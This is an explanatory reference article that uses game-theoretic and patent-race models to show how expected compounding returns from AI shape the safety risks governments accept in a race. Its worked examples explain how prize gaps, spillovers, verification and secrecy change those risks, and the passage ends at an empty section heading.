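# How expected compounding returns from AI affect the risks governments accept in a race

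## The trade between safety and speed, and the terms used to model it

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states try to build and deploy more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Testing a system, guarding it against theft and checking that it acts as its makers intend (the problem of alignment) take time, staff and computing power that could go into the next system instead. A government that wants to be first can skimp on this work, or let its companies and armed forces skimp on it, but it then accepts a higher chance that something goes badly wrong. Since the late 1970s, economists have modeled contests in which rivals spend to be first. In the 2010s, researchers began to add to such models a disaster that becomes more likely when rivals rush.

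How much extra danger a government accepts depends on what it thinks first place is worth, and that depends on how long it expects a lead to last. Many people in the AI debate expect compounding returns, meaning gains that speed up later gains, as when AI accelerates AI research or growth funds more growth. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, after which the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. In the debate recorded in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that falling behind is the most dangerous risk and that the United States cannot wait for proper legislation. When does expecting compounding returns lead a government to accept more deployment risk?

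In a patent race, rivals spend to reach a discovery first, and the winner takes most of the reward. The prize gap is how much more a state gets from being first than from being second. Preemption means moving earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might move first. Added risk is the extra probability of disaster that a state accepts by moving faster.

It matters a great deal whether a risk is private, harming only the actor that takes it, or shared, harming the rival too. In a game by Fernández Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) restates, a company advances 1.0 step in a safe round of development and 1.5 in an unsafe one, but the unsafe rounds build up a private risk that can strike only the company in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a shared risk, since a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits even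 if only one of them pushed too far. Models that run over time express such danger as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 5% a year leaves about a 61% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster.

### Two games

Game theorists describe the basic conflict with two simple games. In either game, an equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

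The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player gets T for defecting alone, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S for cooperating alone, where T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get P, although both would prefer R. If cooperating means developing AI with care, a promise to do so gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it even when it trusts the other completely.

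If R is greater than T, the game becomes a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each restrains itself only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual haste are therefore both equilibria, and the two sides need assurance about each other to choose restraint. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described roughly this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

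*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for which of the two games states are playing. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most economic and military tasks. Two identical states simultaneously choose between a baseline and an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower state still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

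A state that accelerates against a careful rival thus raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.3, the threshold is c = 20. Raising B to 80 lowers it to 4.

In this model, the cost c does not depend on the size of the prize, so a large enough prize gap always produces a prisoner's dilemma. That is hard to accept for the worst disasters, because a state that loses control of its AI or ceases to exist does not collect the prize either.

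### How much added risk is worth taking

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and it lets disaster destroy the prize. Being first is worth W and being second L. Disaster costs D. A careful state facing a careful rival wins half the time, and the probability of disaster is p. Cutting corners adds q to the state's chance of winning and e, the added risk, to the probability of disaster. The expected payoffs are:

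- with care: (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD
- with corners cut: (1 − p − e)[(W + L)/2 + q(W − L)] − (p + e)D

Cutting corners pays if

e < (1 − p) q(W − L) / [q(W − L) + (W + L)/2 + D].

The numerator is what the state gains from better odds, and it depends on the prize gap W − L. The denominator is what the state would lose in a disaster, which is the prize it could now expect plus the damage D. The table sets p at 0 and q at 0.2, so a state that cuts corners wins 70% of the time.

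| Being first (W) | Being second (L) | Disaster (D) | Added risk worth taking, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 11.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 19.4% |
| 300 | 280 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.9% |

When second place becomes worthless, a state tolerates almost six times as much added risk of the same disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. They could do so rationally if they believed that the loser gets nothing and that the harm from a disaster would be no greater than the value of winning.

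Tripling the value of first place raises the tolerated risk by much less than a factor of three. However large W grows, e stays below 28.6% (0.2 divided by 0.7), because a disaster also destroys the prize. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the tolerated risk falls from 11.8% to 1.9%. The disaster affects the decision here because the state's own haste makes it more likely, whereas *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe which falls on both sides cancels out of the decision.

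People discussing compounding tend to overlook the case in the fourth row. First and second place are each worth 200 more than in the first row, the prize gap is still 20, and the tolerated risk falls by half. A state that expects AI to make everybody rich has more to lose but gains no more by being first. Compounding returns make a government less careful only to the extent that the leader keeps them.

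### What changes the terms

Compounding affects the prize gap, W − L. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories it discusses, describes how an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. If that is right, the gap widens every month the leader stays ahead.

A spillover is a benefit or piece of knowledge that passes from the leader to others without their paying its full cost, such as a published method or a medicine that everyone can buy. Spillovers raise L, the other term in the subtraction, and the first two rows of the table show how much that can matter.

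Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stops. When catching up is easy, leads are shorter, so a prize gap has less time to build up. If being ahead is worth 10 a month, a ten-month lead makes a gap of 100 and a two-month lead makes a gap of 20. That change alone lowers the tolerated risk from 11.8% to 2.1%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons to expect short leads: a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's (distillation), and a capable state can steal the leader's model at present levels of security. They concede that better security, or AI that rapidly improves itself, could lengthen leads again.

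Verification means checking that a rival keeps to an agreed limit, through inspections, monitoring or chip counts. It lowers q, the gain in odds from a secret sprint, because a rival that notices the sprint can respond. If verification cuts q from 0.2 to 0.05, the tolerated risk in the second row falls from 11.8% to 3.2%. Verification lowers q only if it detects the sprint within the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a rival begins a secret advance and before the advance is decisive.

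The most prominent recent proposals combine verification with pacing, which means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators access like an employee's so that others can check its commitments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other. Pacing acts directly on p, the probability of disaster. But a lower p also raises the factor (1 − p), so a state tolerates a little more added risk because it is more likely to survive to enjoy a win.

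### When the rival cuts corners too

All these figures are based on the rival staying careful. But a rival with the same payoffs will make the same calculation as the state. If both cut corners, the odds return to even and both face the extra risk. The next table shows the expected payoffs for an added risk of 10%, with W and D at 100. The payoffs are based on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that one hasty state creates the whole danger and a second adds none.

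| | Both careful | Hasty alone | Careful alone | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place worth 0 | 50 | 53 | 17 | 35 |
| Second place worth 80 | 90 | 74.6 | 67.4 | 71 |

The upper row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state cuts corners to raise its payoff from 50 to 53, but when both do so, each gets 35. The lower row is a coordination game, in which neither state wants to cut corners first but each will if its rival does. Narrowing the prize gap has changed the governments' problem from one that calls for enforcement to one that reassurance might solve.

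The upper row also shows why shared risk leads to too much haste. The state that cuts corners alone gains 3, while its rival loses 20 from worse odds and 13 from exposure to a disaster it did nothing to cause, for a total of 33. The hasty state counts neither loss in its own calculation.

The assumption about the second hasty state, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations, can determine whether there is a race at all. If each hasty state instead adds its own 10 points of risk, mutual haste is worth 20 in the upper row, still better than the 17 from staying careful alone, and the dilemma remains. In the lower row, mutual haste falls to 52, below the 67.4 from staying careful. Care is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so there is no race.

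Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. They model the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. These numbers only rank the outcomes. The two authors then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a narrow lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

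This result does not yet favor restraint, because the lone racer now does exactly as well as a state in mutual restraint, and racing is still better against a rival that races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such a game as a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting never does worse and sometimes does better. Restraint is better against a rival that also holds back only if mutual restraint is worth more than 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to argue that cooperation brings further benefits.

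Their better argument is that, by racing, a state can convince its rival that racing is necessary and so cause the race it feared. For a government in the upper row of the table, the right comparison may then be between 50 and 35, because the 53 could not be attained.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds of choices. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both states collect interim returns until it does. If accelerating brings higher interim returns, restraint becomes harder to sustain. When there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, each unit by which a lone accelerator's interim return exceeds the return from mutual care adds nine units to the shared cost needed to keep both states careful. The interim returns are constant from round to round, so this is not yet a model of compounding, but it shows that returns from AI before AGI arrives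 can strengthen the incentive to accelerate even when the final prize is unchanged.

Repeated rounds can also encourage restraint. Each state can stay careful as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently once the other accelerates. That threat can deter both states from accelerating if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and, in the meantime, both do better by being careful than by rushing. It works only if each state can detect that the other has accelerated.

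## 1979–1987: Patent races and the effect of a larger prize

In the games described so far, a state can choose only between care and haste. In models of patent races, each rival chooses how fast to go and must spend more to go faster, so these models can show how much a larger prize speeds up a race. The rivals are firms, but the calculation is the same for a government that wants to get a technology first.

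Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled discovery as a random event that spending makes more likely. Each firm buys a yearly discovery rate h, which is a hazard rate where the event is a discovery instead of a disaster. A firm with h = 0.5 has a 39% chance of succeeding within a year and takes two years on average. The first firm to succeed gets a prize V and the others get nothing. If its rivals' rates add up to a, a firm wins with probability h/(h + a).

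In Loury's model, firms pay for their speed once, at the start. He found that each firm spends less as more rivals join, although the discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. For any given number of firms, each also spends more than is best for society, because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. They added that firms may research too fast and take too little risk, but they meant the risk of betting on an uncertain project, which endangers nobody else.

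Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) changed Loury's assumption about costs. In their model, firms keep paying for speed until one of them makes the discovery. With this change, each firm works faster as rivals join, which is the reverse of Loury's first result.

### How much a larger prize speeds up a race

A simple case shows where the two models part. Let a rate of h cost h²/2, and let r be the discount rate, which measures how much value a prize loses with each year of waiting. A firm's expected payoff is then:

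- if it pays at the start: hV/(r + a + h) − h²/2
- if it pays while the race lasts: (hV − h²/2)/(r + a + h)

The table gives the rate that each firm chooses in equilibrium when r is 0.1.

| | Cost paid at the start (Loury) | Cost paid while the race lasts (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize 1, one firm alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Prize 1, each of two rivals | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Prize 1, each of three rivals | 0.46 | 0.81 |
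| Prize 2, one firm alone | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Prize 2, each of two rivals | 0.71 | 1.36 |

When firms pay their costs at the start, a third rival leads each firm to invest less, because it is more likely to lose and cannot get its money back. A firm that pays as it goes is also more likely to lose when a third rival joins, but the race ends sooner, so it pays for less time. When this firm makes the discovery, it collects the prize, V, but gives up the value of still being in the race. Its best speed is therefore V minus that value. If the prize is 1, being in the race is worth 0.64 to a lone firm, so its best speed is 0.36. With one rival, being in the race is worth only 0.30, and the firm's best speed rises to 0.70.

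The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, objected that this compares a lump sum with a yearly rate of spending. In the right-hand column, a third rival makes each firm work faster but cuts its expected total spending, in present value, from 0.16 to 0.13. Loury's firms also spend less in total. For a contest between two states, the relevant step is from no rival to one, which raises speed in both columns, since Loury's result begins only with the third firm.

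Vickers also sketched a model with both kinds of cost, in which firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until the race is over. In that model, the effect of more rivals could be positive or negative. An AI program also has both kinds of cost, since a state or company builds data centers early but pays for staff and electricity month by month.

Doubling the prize has a much clearer effect. In Lee and Wilde's model, a lone firm raises its speed by half, from 0.36 to 0.54, while each of two rivals nearly doubles its speed, from 0.70 to 1.36. A lone firm will get the prize in any case, so speed only brings it forward, and with a discount rate of 10% a year's delay does not cost much. For a firm with a rival, speed also decides who gets the prize. The firm's best rate is

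h = √(s² + 2sV) − s, where s = r + a.

When a firm has no rival (a = 0) and the prize V is large, h grows roughly with the square root of V. When the firm races an equal rival, h grows almost in proportion to V. Raising V from 1 to 4 increases h from 0.36 to 0.80 for the lone firm and from 0.70 to 2.70 for each of the two rivals.

A government that starts to expect compounding returns would therefore speed up even without a rival, but much more with one. How much more depends on the costs. If it has to pay the costs at the start, doubling the prize raises its speed by 30% when it is alone and by 42% when it has a rival.

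Both governments speed up even if only one becomes more optimistic about the prize. Suppose the first comes to believe the prize is 2 while the second still thinks it is 1. With costs paid over time, the first speeds up from 0.70 to 1.19. The second speeds up from 0.70 to 0.77 because its rival has become faster.

These figures assume that the loser gets nothing, so V is also the prize gap. If the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1 at the moment of discovery, each rival chooses a rate of 0.77, compared with 1.36 when the loser gets nothing. Most of the acceleration comes from the gap and very little from the size of the winner's reward. Economists soon studied how a loser might still gain, mainly by imitating the discovery or adopting it later.

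Speed costs only money in these models, but the spending term could also represent damage from accidents. Suppose that h²/2 is the damage a state expects each year from its own haste, and that the state bears all of it. When the prize doubles, each of two rivals accepts nearly four times as much damage per year (0.93 instead of 0.24). But the race lasts about half as long, so the damage over the whole race roughly doubles.

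Neither rival gains from this in the end. With a prize of 1, a single owner of both laboratories would run each at 0.27, compared with 0.70 when they race, and the two together would be worth 0.73 instead of 0.61. With a prize of 2, the owner would run each at 0.40 instead of 1.36. A larger prize widens the gap between the pace of the race and the pace the two rivals would choose together.

### When a small lead ends the race

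Vickers complained that these are "not really models of races at all", because nobody in them can be ahead. A firm that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to it than one that began yesterday, because its chance of success depends only on what it is spending now. It therefore has no reason to watch its rival's progress.

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled races in which a firm's past research affects its chance of discovery, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their first model, this chance rises with the firm's experience, the time it has spent on research. All firms work at the same fixed speed, and a firm that stops cannot return. The prize is large enough to make the race profitable for one firm but too small to cover the costs of two firms that both stay to the end.

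Under these conditions, any head start, even one day, is enough to keep the rival out of the race. A firm loses money at first, while its chance of discovery is still low. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never quits. From then on the leader will not quit, and since there is not enough profit for two firms, the rival must. The rival can foresee this, so it never starts, although it might have won by luck, and the leader continues as a monopolist. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption because an arbitrarily small lead, ε, is enough to shut the rival out.

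A larger prize can undo this result. If V is high enough for both firms to expect a profit, each stays in the race regardless of what the other does. A government that expects an enormous prize from AI would then not give up just because it is slightly behind.

The leader is also secure only if the follower cannot overtake, or leapfrog, it. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One is in a race with stages, such as a basic invention followed by a patentable design. A follower that happens to finish the first stage first becomes the leader, and the former leader may then quit. Depending on costs and probabilities, a follower may give up at once, try until a certain date, or continue until one of the firms completes the stage.

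The other way is secrecy. Each firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each period it can take one step cheaply or two at more than double the cost. It sees what its rival has done only when the period is over, so a follower that is one step behind can draw level before the leader reacts. The follower's behavior depends on the gap:

- Level rivals both sprint if the finish is near enough.
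- A follower one step behind may sprint or quit, and chooses at random. The leader cannot be sure which, so it sometimes sprints and sometimes goes at the cheap pace.
- A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader goes at the cheap pace.

The effect of a larger prize also depends on the gap between the rivals. Suppose the prize is 10 and a sprint costs 2.4 per period. Level rivals then always sprint over the last four steps. If the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, the follower can at best tie, which is worth 5, and only if the leader takes the slower pace. The leader must sprint 52% of the time to make the follower indifferent about sprinting. If the prize rises to 20, level rivals sprint over the last eight steps, and the leader in the close race sprints 76% of the time. If the gap is two steps or more, the larger prize has no effect.

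The leader is safer when firms can work unseen for less time. If rivals learn of each other's work twice as often, a lead half as large is enough to make the follower quit. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough. Better monitoring makes this race less intense by removing the follower's hope of overtaking the leader in secret. This differs from using monitoring to verify an agreement in which both sides hold back.

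### Level rivals and discouraged laggards

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) dropped the assumption of fixed speeds. Two players take turns spending money to move toward a finishing line. Each sees every move, and the model has no randomness. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

The proof works backward from the finish. Suppose A can reach the finish in one move that costs no more than the prize is worth to it, and B cannot. If B moves closer, A finishes on its next turn and B has wasted its money, so B does nothing. A is therefore safe and can proceed at its own pace. One stage earlier, a player that can jump to such a safe position while its rival cannot is also safe, and the same reasoning applies at each stage back to the start. If both players can jump, whoever has the first move does so, and the other stops competing.

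Who is safe depends on each player's distance from the finish, how highly it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. Vickers worked out an example in which moves follow each other very quickly, speed is the square root of spending and both players are equally patient. In that case, a player that values the prize four times as much as its rival wins from up to twice as far away.

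A prize that grows equally for both states therefore does not change who wins. The loser still gives up, and after the first move the winner speeds up only as much as it would without a rival. But if only one government expects compounding returns, it may drive out a rival that is closer to the goal, provided the rival believes that this government would outspend it.

Such a threat is credible only if the leader can always buy more speed. In Harris and Vickers's model, the leader can answer any challenge by spending more, so the follower gives up however large the prize is. Speed is fixed in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, so a large prize can keep both firms in the race. Which model better fits an AI race depends on whether a leading state can still buy speed when chips, power or skilled people are short.

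Vickers's thesis, which partly reports further joint work with Harris, also considers a player that only wants to stop its rival from winning. For example, an established monopolist may want to keep a new patent from a newcomer even if it has no use for the patent itself. Such a player only needs to be able to respond whenever the rival comes close enough to threaten it, and never has to complete the race. This can deter a rival that is closer to the finish, is more efficient and values the prize more. A state that mainly wants to deny its adversary a technology would have the same advantage, provided it could block the adversary by making progress of its own.

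In these models, players either compete hard at the start or don't compete at all, because they can foresee everything. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines luck and rivalry in one model. It finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds a similar result for a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both firms do more if the follower catches up.

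Vickers's thesis has a version of this race that is simple enough to solve by hand. He compares it to a tug-of-war, since the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. The chance of completing a stage depends on current effort, a rate of h again costs h²/2 per unit of time, and there is no discounting. With a prize of 1 and a winning lead of three stages, the solution is:

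| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% |
| One stage | 0.32 | 0.16 | 81% |
| Two stages | 0.16 | 0.04 | 96% |

The follower reduces its effort first. When it is one stage behind, it makes half the effort it made when the players were level, and when it is two stages behind, it makes an eighth. The leader can then reduce its effort too. The lead is self-reinforcing even though the technology has no compounding returns, because being behind discourages effort, and less effort makes the follower more likely to fall further behind. Doubling the prize doubles every effort in the table but does not change the chances of winning.

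If more effort means more haste, and more haste means more danger, this result implies that a close race is the most dangerous and a race with a clear leader is the safest. This assumes that a laggard can only work harder or give up. In later models, it can also take a larger risk to catch up, so a wide gap can be dangerous too.

### What the models leave out

In all of these models, a firm that fails loses its own money and perhaps the prize, while its rival is no worse off and usually gains. The harm to society is waste, because several firms pay for a discovery that only one of them can patent. Fudenberg and Koh say their own work differs from the early models because the risk is shared. The patent models don't include a disaster that could destroy the prize and so limit the risk worth taking, so each rival's speed keeps rising with V for as long as more money buys more speed.

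The prize is also fixed before the race begins. Unlike in a race with compounding returns, a firm gets the same V whether it wins by a day or by ten years, and it earns nothing from a lead until it finishes.

Vickers came closest to this in the last part of his thesis, where firms compete for a series of patents and each result changes the market for the next race. Whether one firm pulls away depends on how hard the firms compete for customers. If they undercut each other's prices, the firm with the lower costs usually has more to gain from the next patent, so it wins again and extends its lead. If competition is milder, the firm that is behind may have more to gain, and the lead changes hands. Winning one patent does not speed up a firm's research on the next in this model, so the leader pulls away only because it has more to gain from the next patent than its rival does.

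## 1981–2011: Early adoption, imitation and the choice to wait

A patent race ends with a discovery, but rivals also compete over existing technology that both can have. Each must decide when to start using it, and waiting has a benefit because the technology gets cheaper or more reliable with time. A government makes the same kind of decision when it chooses between deploying a capable AI system now and testing it for another year.

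### How fear of the rival brings the date forward

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modeled two identical firms that can each adopt a cost-saving technology. A firm that waits pays less for the technology but forgoes profit, and it loses business if its rival adopts first. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the start. Hoppe (2002), in the survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, points out that this amounts to assuming that neither firm learns of its rival's adoption in time to react. Although the firms are identical, they adopt one after the other, because the technology is worth more to the first adopter than to the second. The first adopter also earns a higher profit.

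Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms react to each other. If one firm plans to adopt on the leader's best date, the other does better by adopting a day earlier, so the first firm plans to adopt a day before that, and so on back to the date at which leading and following are worth the same. Before that date, the technology is so expensive that each firm would rather let the other go first. The leader therefore earns no more than the follower, because it has adopted earlier than its best date to keep its lead.

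The following example uses numbers invented for this report. Two firms each earn 4 a year while neither has the technology and 5 a year once both have it. While only one has it, that firm earns 10 a year and the other earns 2. Adoption costs 100 at the start, and the cost falls by about 10% a year. The discount rate is 5%. Profits in the table are present-value totals after subtracting the cost of adoption.

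| | First adoption | Second adoption | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates fixed in advance | 9.2 years | 16.1 years | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Firms can react | 0.4 years | 16.1 years | 58.7 | 58.7 |

When the firms can react, the leader pays 96 for the technology instead of 40. Both firms end up with less than the 80 each would have had if nobody had invented it.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. In the example, cutting the sole adopter's profit from 10 to 9 is enough. Joint adoption after 27 years is then worth 83.4 to each firm, while a firm that adopted first could get at most 82.7. But a race in which the first firm adopts after 2.2 years is still an equilibrium, so the smaller gain doesn't guarantee that the firms will wait.

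The evidence that firms behave this way is mixed. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of US daily newspapers that could switch to offset presses in the 1960s. A newspaper whose only local rival had closed was less likely to adopt the new press, which fits preemption. Karshenas and Stoneman, who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found little sign that the order of adoption mattered. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* estimates that competition substantially affected when US hospitals bought MRI scanners, but mostly because hospitals took business from each other and less because they tried to preempt their rivals.

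A lasting lead does not guarantee a profit either. In *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, Riordan and Salant (1994) model a technology that keeps improving, so firms can adopt new versions repeatedly. If the firms compete on price, the same firm makes every adoption, but the present value of its profits is zero. A government could therefore be right that whoever leads in AI will stay ahead, and still gain nothing from the lead because of what it gave up to keep it.

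### When waiting makes the technology safer

The next example is also this reference's own, but here waiting reduces a risk instead of a price. A technology fails with probability p(t) = exp(−0.3t) if a state deploys it after t years. The risk is 74% after one year and 22% after five. The risk is private because it affects only the leader, who gets W if the technology works and nothing if it fails. The follower gets L in either case. Both payoffs arrive when the leader deploys, and the discount rate is 5%.

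A state without a rival waits about 6.5 years, until the risk is down to 14%. After that, further delay costs more than the extra safety is worth. With a rival, the first move comes when

1 − p = L/W.

Before that date, the leader's expected reward, W(1 − p), is less than L, so neither state wants to lead. After it, each wants to deploy just before the other. The table compares this date with the one that maximizes their combined payoff.

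| Second place as a share of first (L/W) | First move in the race | Risk at that date | Best date for the two together | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 years | 80% | 5.9 years | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years | 50% | 5.1 years | 21% |
| 0.8 | 5.4 years | 20% | 4.5 years | 26% |

Suppose both governments come to expect compounding returns, and W doubles while L stays the same. If L/W was 0.5, it falls to 0.25, and the first move comes after one year at a risk of 75%, instead of after 2.3 years at 50%. A state without a rival still waits 6.5 years, because a larger prize increases the losses from delay and failure in the same proportion. If L doubles along with W, the timing and risk of the first move in the race also stay the same.

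The third row shows that a race can also be too slow. When L/W is above 0.75, the first deployment comes later than is best for the two states together. This is because the follower collects L only after the other state deploys, and a state deciding whether to lead ignores that benefit to its rival.

When L/W is above about 0.86, the race becomes a waiting game, in which each state would rather be second. Even on the best date for a lone state, leading brings only 86% of W on average, while following brings more without any risk. At L/W = 0.9, the states may wait for each other until 7.7 years have passed, when the risk has fallen to 10% and leading is as good as following. If the follower gets as much as a successful leader, leading never becomes as good as following.

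These figures assume that a leader's failure does not help the follower. If a failed leader instead drops out and leaves the whole prize to its rival, the rival no longer has to hurry, and each side has more reason to let the other go first. At L/W = 0.2, the first move then comes after 2.1 years at a risk of 54%, instead of after 0.7 years at 80%. A shared risk would remove this advantage of waiting.

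### Imitation, and letting the rival go first

Economists have studied several reasons why second place might be worth a lot. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, consider two firms that try to develop an innovation, which the loser may later copy or license from the winner. In their imitation case, the loser can use the innovation for free as soon as the winner develops it. They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

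Free copying delays the first move because the leader takes the risk and the follower shares the benefit. A license fee returns part of that benefit to the leader, which can restart the race. With W at 100 and L at 90, the two states in the example above play a waiting game. If the follower must pay the leader 10 whenever the technology works, they race again, and the first move comes after 4.6 years at a risk of 25%.

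A follower can also learn from the leader whether the technology works. In a 1992 model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adoption reveals the technology's quality to everybody. Each firm therefore wants another to test it first, and there is some chance that none ever does. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar found that patents encourage experimentation and reduce such delays.

Hoppe's own model combines this kind of learning with preemption. An innovation is good with a known probability and worthless otherwise, and the first adoption shows which. The firms race to adopt it if that probability is above a critical value. Below that value they wait, and the second to adopt does better. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore make both firms better off, because they no longer lose their profits by racing to adopt first.

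Golder and Tellis's study of 50 markets, which Hoppe cites, found that late movers were more successful on average and that almost half of the pioneers did not survive. Earlier studies had left out many pioneers that failed, which made being first look safer than it was. The same caution about moving first would help in an AI race if governments thought a new system was likely to fail and could learn from a rival's failure without being harmed by it.

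### Uncertainty and secrecy

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modelled a patent race in which the value of the prize keeps changing unpredictably. Each of two firms chooses when to enter a race like Loury's, paying a fixed cost for a constant hazard rate of success. A firm cannot recover its investment, so waiting has what economists call an option value. If the patent turns out to be worth less, a firm that has not yet invested can stay out.

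Weeds found that a rival destroys this option value only some of the time, even though a firm that waits may lose the patent. When one firm starts its research, the other soon joins in rather than risk losing the patent, so the first firm's head start is short. Because both firms foresee this, they may hold back for fear of setting off a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints near the end.

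Her formulas give exact thresholds. Suppose a project costs 1, its hazard rate of success is 5% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the patent's value has no upward or downward trend. A lone firm would then break even if it invested when the patent was worth 2.

| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | A lone firm invests at | Two rivals invest at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 2.4 (first firm) and 4.7 (second firm) |
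| 50% | 8.5 | 12.8 (both firms) |

When volatility is low, competition leads to an earlier first investment. When it is high, the two firms can wait even longer than a lone firm would, although a race is also a possible equilibrium and leaves both worse off. A higher hazard rate, meaning that success is likely to come sooner, makes a short head start more valuable and a race more likely.

A government might hope that uncertainty about AI will make its rivals hesitate in the same way. But Weeds's result holds only if rivals can learn something by waiting and a short head start doesn't decide the contest. The second condition is less likely to hold when governments expect compounding returns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which builds on Weeds's model, also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing.

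Secrecy can also delay the first move. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve their inventions at random moments, with neither able to see how far the other has come. Either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Waiting may lead to a better invention, but the rival may patent first. As the race goes on, each firm increasingly suspects that its rival is about to finish, so it becomes willing to patent less valuable inventions.

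If the firms can see each other's progress, the race ends sooner on average. Each fears that the other is about to patent, so it lowers its own standard for patenting, which gives the other reason to do the same. When progress is secret, a firm does not know whether its rival is close to patenting, so standards fall more slowly. Even so, the firms eventually settle for inventions that a team sharing the profits would keep improving.

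In the 1983 patent race model of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, better monitoring made the race less intense. The two models can reach different results because Hopenhayn and Squintani let a laggard finish immediately with an inferior invention, while the 1983 model requires it to reach a fixed finish. An AI race resembles Hopenhayn and Squintani's model if a state that is behind can deploy a poorly tested system today. That state would then have a reason to deploy when it sees that its rival is almost ready.

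Hopenhayn and Squintani also apply their model to technology adoption. Subsidies for adoption speed it up, while subsidies for the preparatory work delay adoption because they make waiting cheaper. By this logic, a government that wants its companies to test AI systems for longer would do better to subsidize testing than deployment.

### Whether spillovers always calm a race

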